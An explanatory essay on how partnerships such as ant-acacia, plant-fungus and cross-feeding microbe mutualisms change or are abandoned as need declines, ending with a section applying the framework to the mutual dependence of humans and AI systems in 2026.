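A whistling-thorn can live for more than a century. By the age of 54, a typical tree has changed ants ten times and is more likely than not to have hosted all four species. Growth and mortality measured over eight years may therefore give a wrong estimate of an ant species' value to a tree over its whole life.

In 2010, Palmer and colleagues used the same long-term records to model the trees' lives. For trees of each height, with each ant species or with none, they estimated the yearly chances of surviving, growing, fruiting and changing ants. From these they calculated how fast a population of such trees would grow, their measure of lifetime fitness. They then removed one or more ant species from the model. Trees that those species would have occupied went to the remaining species or stayed empty, in proportion to the usual rates.

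Trees did best with all four ants, including the one that sterilizes them and the one that brings beetles. Fitness usually fell when the model lost a species. The reason is that survival matters most to a young tree and fruit matters most to an old one:

- *C. nigriceps* tends to live on small trees and keeps them alive. It stops them from fruiting, but small trees produce little fruit anyway.
- *C. sjostedti* tends to arrive on large trees. They die more often with it, but they are also more likely to fruit than with any other ant.

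The presence of *C. sjostedti* on a tree predicted later fruiting, but a tree's fruiting in one year did not predict whether this ant would take it over, so the extra fruit does not seem to come from the ant choosing trees that already fruit well. Palmer and colleagues suggest that damaged trees may put more into reproduction, or that trees with this ant have more energy to spare because they make fewer nectar glands and fewer, smaller hollow thorns. A five-year ant-removal experiment in the same part of Kenya linked *C. sjostedti* to lower carbon fixation, so any spare energy would have to come from savings rather than extra photosynthesis.

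The best single partner in the model was *T. penzigi*, a moderate defender that drinks no nectar. *C. mimosae* fights well but often abandons its tree, and a tree without ants is much more likely to die. *T. penzigi* usually stays. It also uses less of the tree's resources, which may matter most early in the tree's life. In an experiment, Palmer et al. (2017) found that saplings with *T. penzigi* grew twice as much on average as saplings with *C. mimosae*. An ant's value as a partner depends on the tree's age and how long the ant stays, as well as how hard it fights.

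These results weaken the case that *C. sjostedti* harms its host trees, but they don't refute it. In the model, it raised a tree's lifetime fitness only if other ants had protected the tree earlier, and it strongly lowered fitness when it was the only ant species. Inside the fences, its share of trees had doubled, and most of the trees there were well below full height, so it may have been arriving before a tree had much fruit to gain. Palmer and colleagues modelled the complete loss of ant species rather than a shift in their shares, so they did not calculate whether the extra fruit would make up for the extra deaths in a fenced savanna.

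## Need varied directly in a trade model and in yeast

Fertilizer and fences changed much else besides need, such as soil acidity and browsing damage. Researchers can control need more precisely in a computer model, by choosing how much a plant can get without its fungus, or in laboratory yeast, by adding the nutrients that two strains supply to each other.

### A plant and a fungus that trade

*A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (Grasso, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) simulates one plant and one fungus that live together for ten time steps. Both need carbon and phosphorus in equal amounts, but the plant is better at gathering carbon and the fungus at gathering phosphorus. In each step they gather nutrients, exchange some, and grow by the amount of whichever nutrient they have less of, a rule called Liebig's law of the minimum. A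 plant with plenty of carbon and little phosphorus can grow only as much as its phosphorus allows, and in the model it cannot save the leftover carbon.

Two equations describe this:

Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ + min(αXₙ + εYₙ, (1 − γ)Xₙ)

Yₙ₊₁ = Yₙ + min((1 − ε)Yₙ, βYₙ + γXₙ)

- Xₙ and Yₙ are the biomass of the plant and the fungus at step n. Both start at 1.
- α is how much phosphorus the plant can gather for itself, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as it could ever use).
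- β is the same for the fungus and carbon.
- γ is the share of its carbon that the plant gives to the fungus.
- ε is the share of its phosphorus that the fungus gives to the plant.
- "min" means the smaller of the two amounts in brackets.

Here α and β measure self-sufficiency, so a plant with a low α has a high need for its fungus. They are unrelated to the α and β in the model by Jäger and colleagues.

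Suppose the plant gives 40% of its carbon, the fungus gives 50% of its phosphorus, and the fungus gathers no carbon, as is true of arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi. If the plant can gather 10% of its phosphorus alone, after the exchange it has 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 units of phosphorus and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 units of carbon, so it grows by 0.6. Without the exchange, it would have 1 unit of carbon but only 0.1 units of phosphorus, and would grow by 0.1.

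Now suppose the plant can gather 85% of its phosphorus. After the exchange it has 1.35 units of phosphorus but still only 0.6 of carbon, so it again grows by 0.6. Without the exchange it would grow by 0.85. The partners are trading the same amounts as before, but the fungus has become a parasite. The threshold is 60%, where the plant grows by 0.6 with or without the exchange.

Running the equations for all ten steps on the same terms gives these final sizes:

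| Phosphorus the plant can gather alone | Plant without trade | Plant with trade | Fungus without trade | Fungus with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 64 | 1 | 51 |
| 60% | 110 | 110 | 1 | 52 |
| 85% | 470 | 110 | 1 | 52 |

The fungus does about equally well in all three cases. It loses nothing when the plant no longer needs it, provided the plant keeps giving it the same share of carbon.

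### Letting the terms of trade evolve

Grasso and colleagues then let only the shares that the partners gave, γ and ε, evolve. They chose 231 combinations of self-sufficiency, from 0 to 100% for each partner, and held each one fixed while populations of plants and fungi evolved for up to 2,000 generations. A share could become negative, in which case one partner took the nutrient from the other.

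A stable mutualism evolved in 66% of the combinations. In another 8%, the terms settled in a range that included both mutualism and parasitism, and the remaining 25% had no stable exchange. Mutualism could always persist when both partners were at most 75% self-sufficient. Once either reached 95%, no exchange was stable.

These two thresholds are more informative than the 66%, which depends on how many combinations of each kind the team tested. Grasso and colleagues also used a lenient standard, counting an exchange as at least partly stable if one of the 36 runs that started there stayed there for 500 generations. In 12% of the combinations, usually where one partner was at least 85% self-sufficient, some runs later drifted away and ended in extinction.

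Mutualism survived moderate independence because the partners could trade less. A plant that gathers 85% of its phosphorus can use only 85% of its carbon when it lives alone, so it can give away the other 15% without growing less. The exchange was parasitic when the plant gave the fungus 40% of its carbon, but it is mutualistic again if the plant gives 10%. The plant then grows by 0.9 in the first step, compared with 0.85 without trade, and the fungus grows by 0.1 instead of not at all.

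The plant has less spare carbon as it becomes more self-sufficient, falling to 5% when it can gather 95% of its phosphorus and to zero at 100%. The possible gain from trade shrinks too, so selection only weakly maintains the terms of trade, and random changes can shift them into a range where one partner cannot grow.

The model may help resolve the dispute over whether a plant loses anything by feeding a fungus. In the model, giving away carbon doesn't reduce the growth of a plant that lacks the phosphorus to use it, but does reduce the growth of a well-fed plant. That fits the results from the well-fed orange trees in Florida.

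The model also shows why the amount of phosphorus delivered is a poor measure of benefit. The plant at 85% received half a unit from its fungus and could use none of it. Grasso and colleagues found that only an organism that depended heavily on its partner grew best when it received the most nutrient from that partner. This is another reason not to treat the large deliveries in the Montana grasslands as a large benefit.

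However, each run kept self-sufficiency constant, so the results show which exchanges can last at a given level of need, but not whether two partners would adjust their terms of exchange in time if need fell suddenly. Eight years of fertilizer is a very short time compared with 2,000 plant generations.

### Extinction through mutual harm

Even where a stable mutualism was possible, some runs ended in extinction, depending on the initial terms. If both partners started out taking from each other, they often evolved to take more until one or both could no longer grow.

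A plant that already has more carbon than it can use can still gain by taking carbon from the fungus, because this weakens the fungus. Suppose that each partner is 80% self-sufficient and the fungus takes phosphorus equal to 20% of its own size. In the first step, the plant grows by 0.6 whether or not it takes carbon in return. But if it takes carbon in the same proportion, the fungus grows to only 1.6 instead of 1.8, and so takes less phosphorus in the next step. The plant then grows by 0.96 instead of 0.92.

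Plants that do more damage therefore outgrow plants that do less, and the same is true of the fungi. Both populations end up worse off than if none of them had taken anything. Biologists call this Darwinian extinction, in which natural selection favours traits that help individuals outcompete others, even though those traits destroy the population.

In the model, as either partner became more self-sufficient, a wider range of trade terms led to mutual harm. A partner that can gather nothing for itself dies if the other takes from it, so an exploitative relationship can't last long enough to escalate. Grasso and colleagues suggest that arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi may have had a stable partnership with plants for over 400 million years partly because they lost the ability to find their own carbon early on. Other root fungi, whose ancestors could probably live on dead matter, have a less stable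 history with plants. The parallel is loose because the model leaves out most of what real fungi do.

### One partner and no alternative

The plant in this model has one fungus and cannot leave it, choose another or punish it. Grasso and colleagues left these options out to see whether mutualism could last without them. It could, through partner fidelity feedback, in which each partner's growth depends on the other's. A plant that gave too little carbon ended up with a smaller fungus and less phosphorus in later steps.

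More partners could weaken the result. If a plant has several fungi, each has less influence on how the plant grows, and one that gives nothing can benefit from a plant that the others keep healthy. But a plant that could leave a harmful fungus might avoid the spiral of mutual harm.

James Bever, who later co-wrote the wild onion study, modelled a plant with both helpful and unhelpful fungi in *Preferential allocation, physio-evolutionary feedbacks, and the stability and environmental patterns of mutualism* (2015). The plant has to give carbon to both before it can tell them apart, and the unhelpful fungi grow faster on this first supply because they use none of it to deliver phosphorus. The plant then sends extra carbon, mostly to the helpful fungi, until it has all the phosphorus it needs.

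With the values that Bever used for illustration, unhelpful fungi die out if the plant can meet less than 25% of its phosphorus need alone. Above that, the two kinds coexist, and the balance shifts as the plant becomes more self-sufficient:

| Phosphorus need the plant can meet alone | Helpful fungi as a share of all fungi |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100% |
| 40% | 62% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 80% | 13% |

So a plant that can meet 60% of its need keeps a stable mutualism in the model by Grasso and colleagues, where it has a single fungus, but has mostly unhelpful partners in Bever's model, where several fungi share the plant. The exact figures depend on the chosen values, but the models differ for a more general reason. A plant with several fungi has to keep favouring the good ones, and it does so because it needs phosphorus. The wild onions behaved roughly as Bever assumed, but he notes that legumes in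 another experiment favoured their best rhizobia no less when they had more nitrogen.

Neither model covers the poorest soils well. Grasso and colleagues assume that the fungus can always gather as much phosphorus as it can use, but in extremely poor soil, mycorrhizal fungi do not improve a plant's phosphorus supply. Many plants there have no such fungi and get phosphorus through specialised roots.

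### Two yeast strains that feed each other

In *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature*, Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016) changed need in living cells, using two engineered strains of yeast. One strain cannot make the amino acid tryptophan but makes extra leucine, another amino acid. The other has the reverse traits. Each strain releases some of its extra amino acid into the shared liquid, where the other can take it up.

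Every day Hoek and colleagues moved a tenth of each culture into fresh liquid. A strain had to multiply tenfold in a day, about 3.3 doublings, or it would gradually disappear. The fresh liquid contained set amounts of both amino acids, with eight times as much leucine as tryptophan, roughly the ratio inside yeast cells. The more amino acids they added, the less each strain needed the other. To find out whether a strain gained from the other, they compared its numbers in the mixture with its numbers when grown alone at the same concentrations.

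| Tryptophan and leucine added (micromoles per litre) | Leucine producer | Tryptophan producer | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Dies out | Dies out | Failed mutualism |
| 1 and 8 | Survives only with its partner | Survives only with its partner | Obligate mutualism |
| 8 and 64 | Survives alone, does better with its partner | Survives alone, does better with its partner | Facultative mutualism |
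| 32 and 256 | Does worse with its partner | Hardly affected | Harm to one side |
| Up to 200 and 1,600 | Eventually displaces its partner | Eventually dies out | Competitive exclusion |

The full experiment covered 16 concentrations and showed further stages between these. The leucine producer could live alone with 2 micromoles of tryptophan, while the tryptophan producer needed 32 of leucine, so there was a range in which only one of them depended on the other. A stage of parasitism, in which one strain gained at the other's expense, came between facultative mutualism and competition. Some mixtures had not settled after seven days, so Hoek and colleagues estimated their outcomes from how fast each strain was growing.

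Mutualism also failed when the strains needed each other too much. With no added amino acids, they could not supply each other fast enough to keep up with the daily dilution. With 1 or 8 micromoles added, they could survive together only if they started with enough cells and a reasonable balance between the strains.

### How a partner becomes a competitor

A simple model reproduced the order of these stages. In it, each cell of the leucine producer multiplies at the rate

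r × (Y + a) / (Y + a + κ) × (1 − X − Y),

where X and Y are the numbers of leucine and tryptophan producers as shares of the most cells the culture can hold. The amount of added amino acid is a, and κ, set at 0.12, controls how soon extra amino acid stops making a difference. The maximum growth rate, r, is 1 for this strain. Growth has to reach 0.5 to make up for dilution.

In the formula, the partner raises growth by supplying tryptophan (the middle term) and lowers it by using up space and food (the last term). Suppose the partner fills a fifth of the culture (Y = 0.2). When a is 0.09, its tryptophan raises the middle term from 0.43 to 0.71. The leucine producer could not survive alone at that level, because 0.43 is below 0.5. When a is 0.9, the partner raises the middle term only from 0.88 to 0.90, but it competes as strongly as before because it still fills a fifth of the culture.

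The strains are almost genetically identical, so they compete for nearly everything. When Hoek and colleagues reduced this competition in the model, mutualism persisted over a wider range and some of the other outcomes disappeared. In a commentary, *Orienting the Interaction Compass* (2016), Elizabeth Pringle points out that partners at different levels of the food chain are unlikely to become competitors, because they have different requirements. A plant and its fungus are more likely to move towards parasitism.

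The model was less accurate about which strain would do better. It predicted that the leucine producer would outnumber its partner over a much wider range of concentrations than the producer actually did. Pringle suggests that making leucine may burden the producer more when the other strain is thriving. The model includes the burden of production only as part of each strain's overall growth rate.

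Hoek and colleagues raised both amino acids together, so both strains became less dependent at once. *Modeling microbial cross-feeding at intermediate scale portrays community dynamics and species coexistence* varies the two supplies separately in a similar pair of bacteria, one needing leucine and the other lysine. Mutualism again lasted over a broad range of supplies. But adding enough leucine alone freed the first strain from needing its partner and eliminated the second, which still depended on the first for lysine as much as before.

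The yeast experiment also suggested that an observer could in principle distinguish a partnership close to collapse from one in which a strain is about to displace the other, without growing either strain alone. Hoek and colleagues started cultures from 48 different mixtures of the strains. In cultures with little amino acid, the ratio between the strains quickly became steady while their total numbers changed slowly. With plenty of amino acid, the total settled quickly, but the ratio was still changing after five days. Using these patterns would be much harder outside a laboratory, where other species and changing conditions also affect the numbers.

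### Whether cross-feeding evolves away

The yeast experiment lasted about a week, and the strains did not have to evolve for the relationship to change. Over longer periods, added nutrients could favour cells that stop producing anything for their partners. When Hoek and colleagues added such a strain to their model, it could not invade at intermediate amino acid concentrations but took over at high ones.

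Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthen or Weaken*, review experiments on how cross-feeding evolves. In one, by van Tatenhove-Pel and colleagues, cooperative microbes outcompeted cheaters as long as the cheaters depended on them completely. Cheaters won once they could reach 10% of the community's maximum size on their own. That is far below the 75% self-sufficiency at which mutualism still survived in the plant and fungus model. However, the cheaters competed directly with cooperators for the same benefits, while the single fungus in that model faces no such competition.

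The clearest test of added nutrients used bacteria from the leaves of *Flaveria*, a group of plants in the daisy family. In *Cross-feeding niches among commensal leaf bacteria*, Murillo-Roos, Abdullah and colleagues (2022) studied *Pseudomonas* strains that cannot live on sucrose alone but can live on substances released by *Pantoea*, another bacterium. They grew the two together for 25 days in either a poor medium (sucrose alone) or a rich one (sucrose and amino acids), and swapped the conditions near the end. Selection favoured some of the cross-feeding relationships in the poor medium and worked against them in the rich one. As with the clover, the harm appeared when the need returned. Communities that had evolved in the rich medium grew less well after the switch to the poor one, according to Luo and colleagues.

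Microbes can also regain their independence. Luo and colleagues describe two strains of *E. coli* that each relied on the other for an amino acid. Under stress, one strain evolved a way around its inability to make the amino acid it needed and survived without its partner, which died out.

But a generous supply of nutrients can create new needs. When D'Souza and Kost grew *E. coli* with amino acids in the medium, many cells lost the ability to make their own. After 2,000 generations, the strains they tested needed an average of ten amino acids from outside, and some needed all 20. Such cells can live without a partner only while the supply continues.

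Dependence can deepen even when an alternative is available. *Enhanced metabolic entanglement emerges during the evolution of an interkingdom microbial community* describes yeast that evolved alongside *E. coli* and relied on it for the amino acid arginine. The yeast came to use arginine as its main nitrogen source too, although the medium always contained ammonium, another nitrogen source.

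## Partnerships abandoned when a substitute appeared

Clover and whistling-thorn acacias still had partners after their need for them declined, but often worse ones. A host can also give up its partner, another outcome that Sachs and Simms listed. Some plant lineages no longer host arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, one group of single-celled organisms has lost its mitochondria, and American farmers replaced most of their horses and mules with tractors. Usually something else took over the partner's work, though not always before the host gave the partner up.

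### How often plants have lost their fungi

According to Brundrett and Tedersoo's *Evolutionary history of mycorrhizal symbioses and global host plant diversity* (2018), about 72% of vascular plant species (land plants other than mosses and their relatives) form arbuscular mycorrhizas. Another 8% form no mycorrhizas, and 7% form arbuscular ones inconsistently. Most of the rest, including orchids, form mycorrhizas with other kinds of fungi.

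To find out how often plants have lost arbuscular fungi, biologists record which living species on a family tree host the fungi. They then fit a model of how often lineages lose or regain the partnership, and use it to estimate whether each ancestor hosted the fungi.

Maherali, Oberle and colleagues (2016), in *Mutualism persistence and abandonment during the evolution of the mycorrhizal symbiosis*, traced the partnership between plants and mycorrhizal fungi across about 3,000 species of seed plants, whose common ancestor most likely hosted arbuscular fungi. Lineages rarely went directly from a normal partnership to none, and when they did, the loss was generally permanent. More often, they first went through a stage of hosting the fungi only weakly. Even from that stage, a return to the full partnership was about ten times as likely as a complete loss.

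Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018), in *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, used data on 3,736 plant species to estimate that plants had completely lost arbuscular fungi about 25 times, give or take eight, in more than 350 million years. The count excludes plants that dropped only some of these fungi and lineages that lost them all and died out. Brundrett and Tedersoo give a higher figure of 30 to 50, but they include the origins of plants that host the fungi inconsistently.

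A smaller benefit is rarely enough to end the partnership. Kuyper and Jansa (2023), in *Arbuscular mycorrhiza*, point out that most plants have kept their mycorrhizal fungi even when the plants perform worse with them.

### What replaced the fungi

Most of the lineages that lost arbuscular fungi have another way to get scarce nutrients.

| Substitute | How the plant gets nutrients | Examples |
|---|---|---|
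| Ectomycorrhizal fungi | Trades with a different group of fungi | Pines |
| Ericoid fungi | Trades with fungi suited to poor heathland soil | Heathers |
| Cluster roots | Grows dense clusters of fine roots that take up phosphorus | Many members of the protea family |
| Carnivory | Traps and digests small animals | Sundews, bladderworts |
| Parasitism | Takes nutrients from other plants | Broomrapes |

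Werner and colleagues found that a model in which the fungal partnership and its substitutes affected each other's evolution fitted the data far better than one in which they evolved separately. Lineages with neither fungi nor a substitute regained the fungi at about ten times the rate at which lineages with fungi lost them. Some lineages seem to have acquired the substitute before losing the fungi, and others afterward.

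Plants that had both the fungi and a substitute also tended not to keep both. Werner and colleagues suggest that the two often supply such similar nutrients that a plant gains too little from the second for it to be worth keeping. Many legumes, however, keep both rhizobia and fungi, which mainly supply different nutrients.

Plants with these substitutes still needed nutrients but had a better way to get them in places where arbuscular fungi were less successful. Cluster roots work in soils with extremely little phosphorus, carnivory works in swamps, and some ectomycorrhizal fungi work in the cold. So the substitutes didn't necessarily spread because nutrients had become plentiful, as happens in a fertilized field.

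### Carnivorous plants at different stages of loss

Carnivorous plants evolved several times, so biologists can compare separate cases of the same substitution. In *Convergent losses of arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis in carnivorous plants*, Montero, Freund and Fukushima (2025) searched for 75 genes associated with the fungal partnership. Of the 16 carnivorous genera they examined, 14 lacked most of these genes. The Australian pitcher plant *Cephalotus* lacked 60 of them, while starfruit, its closest relative in the study, had nearly all. When they added fungal spores to the roots of *Cephalotus*, no fungal structures formed.

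*Brocchinia reducta*, a carnivorous South American relative of the pineapple, may be losing its partnership with mycorrhizal fungi now. Its genus is only about 1.9 million years old. Montero and colleagues detected 50 of the 75 genes in *B. reducta*, but found only a dozen arbuscules, all stunted, in the roots of three plants. A non-carnivorous species from the same genus formed normal arbuscules. The experiment used potted nursery plants, so it does not show what happens in the wild.

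The other exception, the South African shrub *Roridula gorgonias*, has 67 of the genes and hosts the fungi normally. It catches insects on sticky hairs but has no enzymes to digest them. Bugs living on the plant eat the catch, and the plant absorbs nutrients from their droppings. Montero and colleagues suggest that it may have kept the fungi because it has to share its prey.

A distant ancestor of sundews and their relatives lost its fungal partners before carnivory evolved, so carnivory cannot have caused the loss. Montero and colleagues found almost none of the genes for this symbiosis anywhere in the order Caryophyllales, which also includes carnations, beets and cacti. The ancestor's descendants could not easily restore the missing genes, so they may have had more to gain from a new source of nutrients.

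This finding also casts doubt on some of the data behind the larger reconstructions. Some older lists record members of the Caryophyllales as hosts of arbuscular fungi, and later studies have reused those lists. Werner and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they assumed that a quarter of their records were wrong, but they distributed the errors at random. Errors concentrated in one order could make a single ancient loss look like several recent ones.

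### Plants with no obvious substitute

Werner and colleagues argue that a plant lineage's loss of its fungi lasts only when the plant has a substitute. In their reconstruction, every lineage with neither fungi nor a substitute had lost its fungi within the past 30 million years. They suggest that such plants soon die out or regain the partnership, unless they have an unnoticed substitute.

Bruyant, Gillespie and colleagues (2026), in *Helotiales fungi as potential nutritional partners for non-mycorrhizal plants*, give much older dates. They looked for five genes essential to the partnership in the cabbage, carnation and sedge families and found none. They concluded that the three lineages lost the partnership between 90 and 122 million years ago. Some sedges have specialised roots similar to cluster roots, but the cabbage and carnation families have no well-established substitute.

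Bruyant and colleagues compared 252 wild plants from these families and from mycorrhizal families at seven grassland sites. The plants without arbuscular fungi generally had about as much phosphorus in their shoots as their neighbours. They had less at the two sites with the poorest soil, although the difference was not significant once the team accounted for how closely the plants were related.

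The team used machine learning to find which root fungi best predicted a plant's phosphorus, and many of these belonged to the order Helotiales. In a greenhouse, two of them raised the concentration of phosphorus in the shoots of alpine rock-cress, a member of the cabbage family, by 42–88%. Isotope tracing showed that the fungi could pass phosphorus to their hosts.

These fungi may be a substitute for the cabbage family, but they also live in plants that have kept their arbuscular partners, and the two groups had very similar root fungi overall. If any helpful root fungus counts as a substitute, few plants would lack one, and the claim that lasting loss requires a substitute becomes hard to test. The evidence is better for pines and pitcher plants, whose substitutes are conspicuous and absent from their relatives.

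### A cell that lost its mitochondria

Mitochondria are the compartments in which most complex cells use oxygen to release energy from food. They descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell. The last common ancestor of all known complex life, including animals, plants and fungi, already had them. Over time the bacteria lost most of their genes or passed them to the host's nucleus.

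Cells that live with little oxygen have less use for mitochondria, yet nearly all keep a reduced version. Some of these remnants produce no energy. They persist largely because they assemble iron–sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many essential proteins need.

*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has no remnant of a mitochondrion. In *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* (2016), Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues searched its genome for genes that cells need to build or supply a mitochondrion. They found no genes for importing proteins into one, and none for the usual mitochondrial way of making iron–sulphur clusters. The cell gets energy by breaking down sugar in the cytosol, its main fluid.

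Failure to find a gene can mean that the search was too weak, so the team used similar methods to look for the genes of another compartment, the Golgi complex. Nobody had seen a Golgi complex in *Monocercomonoides* under a microscope either, but the team found genes for it. That makes it much more likely that the mitochondrial genes are really missing.

In their place, *Monocercomonoides* has genes that an ancestor acquired from bacteria. They encode a system called SUF, which also makes iron–sulphur clusters. A free-living relative, *Paratrimastix*, has SUF genes too but still has a remnant mitochondrion, so *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* puts the arrival of SUF before the loss of the mitochondrion. The organelle seems to have become dispensable after this substitute appeared.

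Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, describe organisms that went only part of the way:

- *Pygsuia* replaced the usual system with SUF, but SUF works inside its remnant mitochondrion, so the cell still needs the compartment.
- *Entamoeba histolytica*, a human gut parasite, probably makes all its iron–sulphur clusters in the cytosol with a different bacterial system. Its remnant makes no energy either. But it produces sulphur compounds that the parasite needs to form cysts, which probably explains why the parasite has kept it.

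*Entamoeba* had replaced the service that biologists thought kept these remnants in existence, and a smaller one was apparently enough to preserve the organelle.

Complete loss of mitochondria still appears to have happened only once. Novák, Treitli and colleagues found no mitochondrial genes in two relatives of *Monocercomonoides* from the same group, the oxymonads (*Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, 2023). The three species probably inherited the loss from a common ancestor that lived about 100 million years ago. One relative's genome is fragmentary, but the other's is nearly complete.

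### Horses and mules on American farms

Horses and mules pulled ploughs, wagons and harvesting machines, and people fed, sheltered and bred them. The US Department of Agriculture counted about 26.7 million of these animals on farms in 1918. By 1960 about 3.1 million remained, a fall of 88%. The number of tractors on farms rose from about 250,000 in 1920 to 4.7 million in 1960, while cars and trucks took over transport.

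The change took decades partly because early tractors could do only some of the animals' work. They could plough and power threshing machines, but most were too clumsy to weed between rows of growing maize or cotton, so a farmer who bought one often kept some horses. General-purpose tractors such as the Farmall, which International Harvester introduced in 1924, could work between the rows, and farmers then had less reason to keep horses.

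Keeping an unneeded horse was expensive. In the 1910s, roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland went to feeding horses and mules. A horse has to eat even when idle, while a tractor burns fuel only when it runs. A farmer who kept a full team after buying a tractor would have been feeding a partner that was no longer much use, like a well-fed citrus tree with its fungi.

Farmers could stop keeping horses, however. They bred fewer foals, let working animals grow old without replacing them, and sent many to slaughter. Mules depended on people even more than horses did, because they are almost always sterile and every new generation required someone to mate a donkey with a horse.

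Most of the remaining horses do other things. The American Horse Council, an industry group, estimated that the United States had 9.2 million horses in 2005, with more than 70% used for recreation or showing and about 9% for racing. Some still work on ranches, and many Amish farmers still plough with them. The 2005 estimate exaggerates the recovery because it includes horses kept away from farms, which the earlier counts left out. Still, it shows that a population can partly recover after its old work has gone if people want it for something new.

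### What makes abandonment possible

A host can abandon a partner only if it can keep the partner out or stop supporting it. The genes Bruyant and colleagues looked for included ones that let a fungus into the root and ones that supply it with fats. A plant without these genes doesn't let the fungi in or feed them. An acacia that cuts its rewards still has places for ants to nest, so different ants occupy it.

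A plant that loses its symbiosis genes shuts out good fungal partners as well as bad ones, and the loss is hard to undo. A plant that instead lowers colonisation when phosphorus is plentiful can host the fungi again when phosphorus runs short. This flexibility may explain why so many plants have kept a partner that is sometimes a burden.

Abandonment is also more likely if a substitute does everything the partner does. *Entamoeba* kept its remnant mitochondrion for one remaining function, and farmers kept horses for weeding. The fences in Kenya replaced only one of the ants' two kinds of defence. If the substitute is incomplete, the host may keep supporting the partner at a lower level, and a less beneficial partner may then replace it.

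How a partner can respond when it is no longer needed depends partly on who controls its reproduction. People decided which horses bred, so horses had no opportunity to evolve ways of obtaining food from farmers who no longer wanted them. The remnant mitochondrion that the ancestor of *Monocercomonoides* lost probably had no DNA, since those of its known relatives have none. Without genes of its own, the remnant could not evolve to exploit the cell. Rhizobia and mycorrhizal fungi, by contrast, reproduce outside their hosts' control. As Grasso and colleagues note, plants take up mycorrhizal fungi from their surroundings instead of inheriting them, so each new plant may meet fungi that evolved with other hosts.

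That independence also protects the fungi from abandonment, because when one plant lineage stops hosting them, they still have most other plants. American mules had no such alternative to farmers, and their numbers collapsed when farmers stopped breeding them. A partner that depends on one host for both food and reproduction can't easily become a parasite, but it has the most to lose if the host finds a substitute.

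Some of the roughly 25 losses may have begun with fungi that had already become parasites. Werner and colleagues allow that harmful fungi may have led some plants to switch to other partners or specialised roots, because a plant gains more from a substitute when its existing partner harms it. Their reconstruction cannot detect this, since it records whether a plant hosts fungi but not whether the fungi help it.

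## What humans and AI systems supply to each other in 2026

AI systems now depend on people at least as much as mules once depended on American farmers, because people build them, power them and decide which ones to keep running. But some researchers think people could end up in the mules' position, living off an economy that AI runs and that needs little human work.

### Which side is the host

At present people are the host, because they pay for AI systems, supply their electricity and chips, and can switch them off. If AI systems came to do most of the work, people would live on what an AI-based economy produced, and that economy would be the host.

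| | People as host | AI-based economy as host |
|---|---|---|
| The host supplies | Money, electricity, chips, data | Income, goods, services |
| The partner supplies | Answers, code and other work | Labour, judgement, political support |
| If people need AI less | The host can drop its partner, or go on paying for it | The partner can leave |
| If AI needs people less | The partner can leave | The host can drop its partner, or go on supporting it |

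What declining need means depends on which partner is considered the host. If people are the host, an AI that no longer needs them resembles bacteria that return to living without a host. If the AI-based economy is the host, the same AI resembles a plant in fertilized soil, and people resemble its fungi. Both descriptions can be partly true. For example, an office worker may pay for a chatbot while working for a firm that could replace her with one.

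### What AI systems take from people

People supply AI systems and the companies that develop them with data, code, evaluation, capital, chips, electricity and physical work. AI has replaced human contributions much more in some of these areas than in others.

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. Many then paid people to write worked solutions for the model to imitate. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that a model could improve without such solutions. Its R1-Zero model practised on problems whose answers a computer could check, and its score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model write its own programming problems as well. Both models needed less new writing from people, but they still relied on the human text they had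 already been trained on.

Synthetic text is a poorer substitute for human text where no computer can check it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that when each model was trained on the previous model's output, the rarer features of the original data gradually disappeared. Other researchers avoided the problem by keeping the human text and adding synthetic text to it. AI systems also rely on people for current local information. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) points out that a chatbot cannot see what has just changed around a user unless the user reports it.

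Programming has changed more. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in October 2025 that AI was writing about 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. AlphaEvolve, an AI system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. The saving is small, but it came from AI improving the process that produces AI. People still chose the problem and supplied the test used to score each attempt.

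AI models also grade much of the work that other models do in training. Yet developers apparently still want human judgement where a computer can't check the answer. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to write and grade training material, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day.

AI still depends almost entirely on people for physical inputs. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's consumption, according to the International Energy Agency. People build and maintain the power stations, chip factories and data centres, while AI helps mostly with design. In their essay series The Intelligence Curse (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect the need for human manual work to fall as robots improve.

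An AI system's access to capital depends on the law as well as on its abilities. AI systems generally cannot own property, so whatever they earn belongs to a company, and people decide how much of it to spend on more AI.

An AI could do nearly all the tasks needed to build its successor and still be unable to build it. Just as a plant's scarcest nutrient limits its growth, a system that writes all its own code still stops if nobody maintains the power supply. AI's need for people has clearly fallen in programming and in some kinds of data and grading. But its independence, the share of its output that it could produce without human cooperation, is still close to zero.

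### What people take from AI

People use AI to write, program, study and screen for disease, among other things. Their need for it can change even if the AI stays the same. Suppose a student scores 60 on a mathematics test without AI and 85 with it, so that the need, measured as the difference, is 25 points. If the student lets the AI do the work for a year and the unaided score drops to 50, the need rises to 35. If the AI instead teaches the student enough to score 75 alone, the need falls to 10. To find out which is happening, researchers have to test people without the AI.

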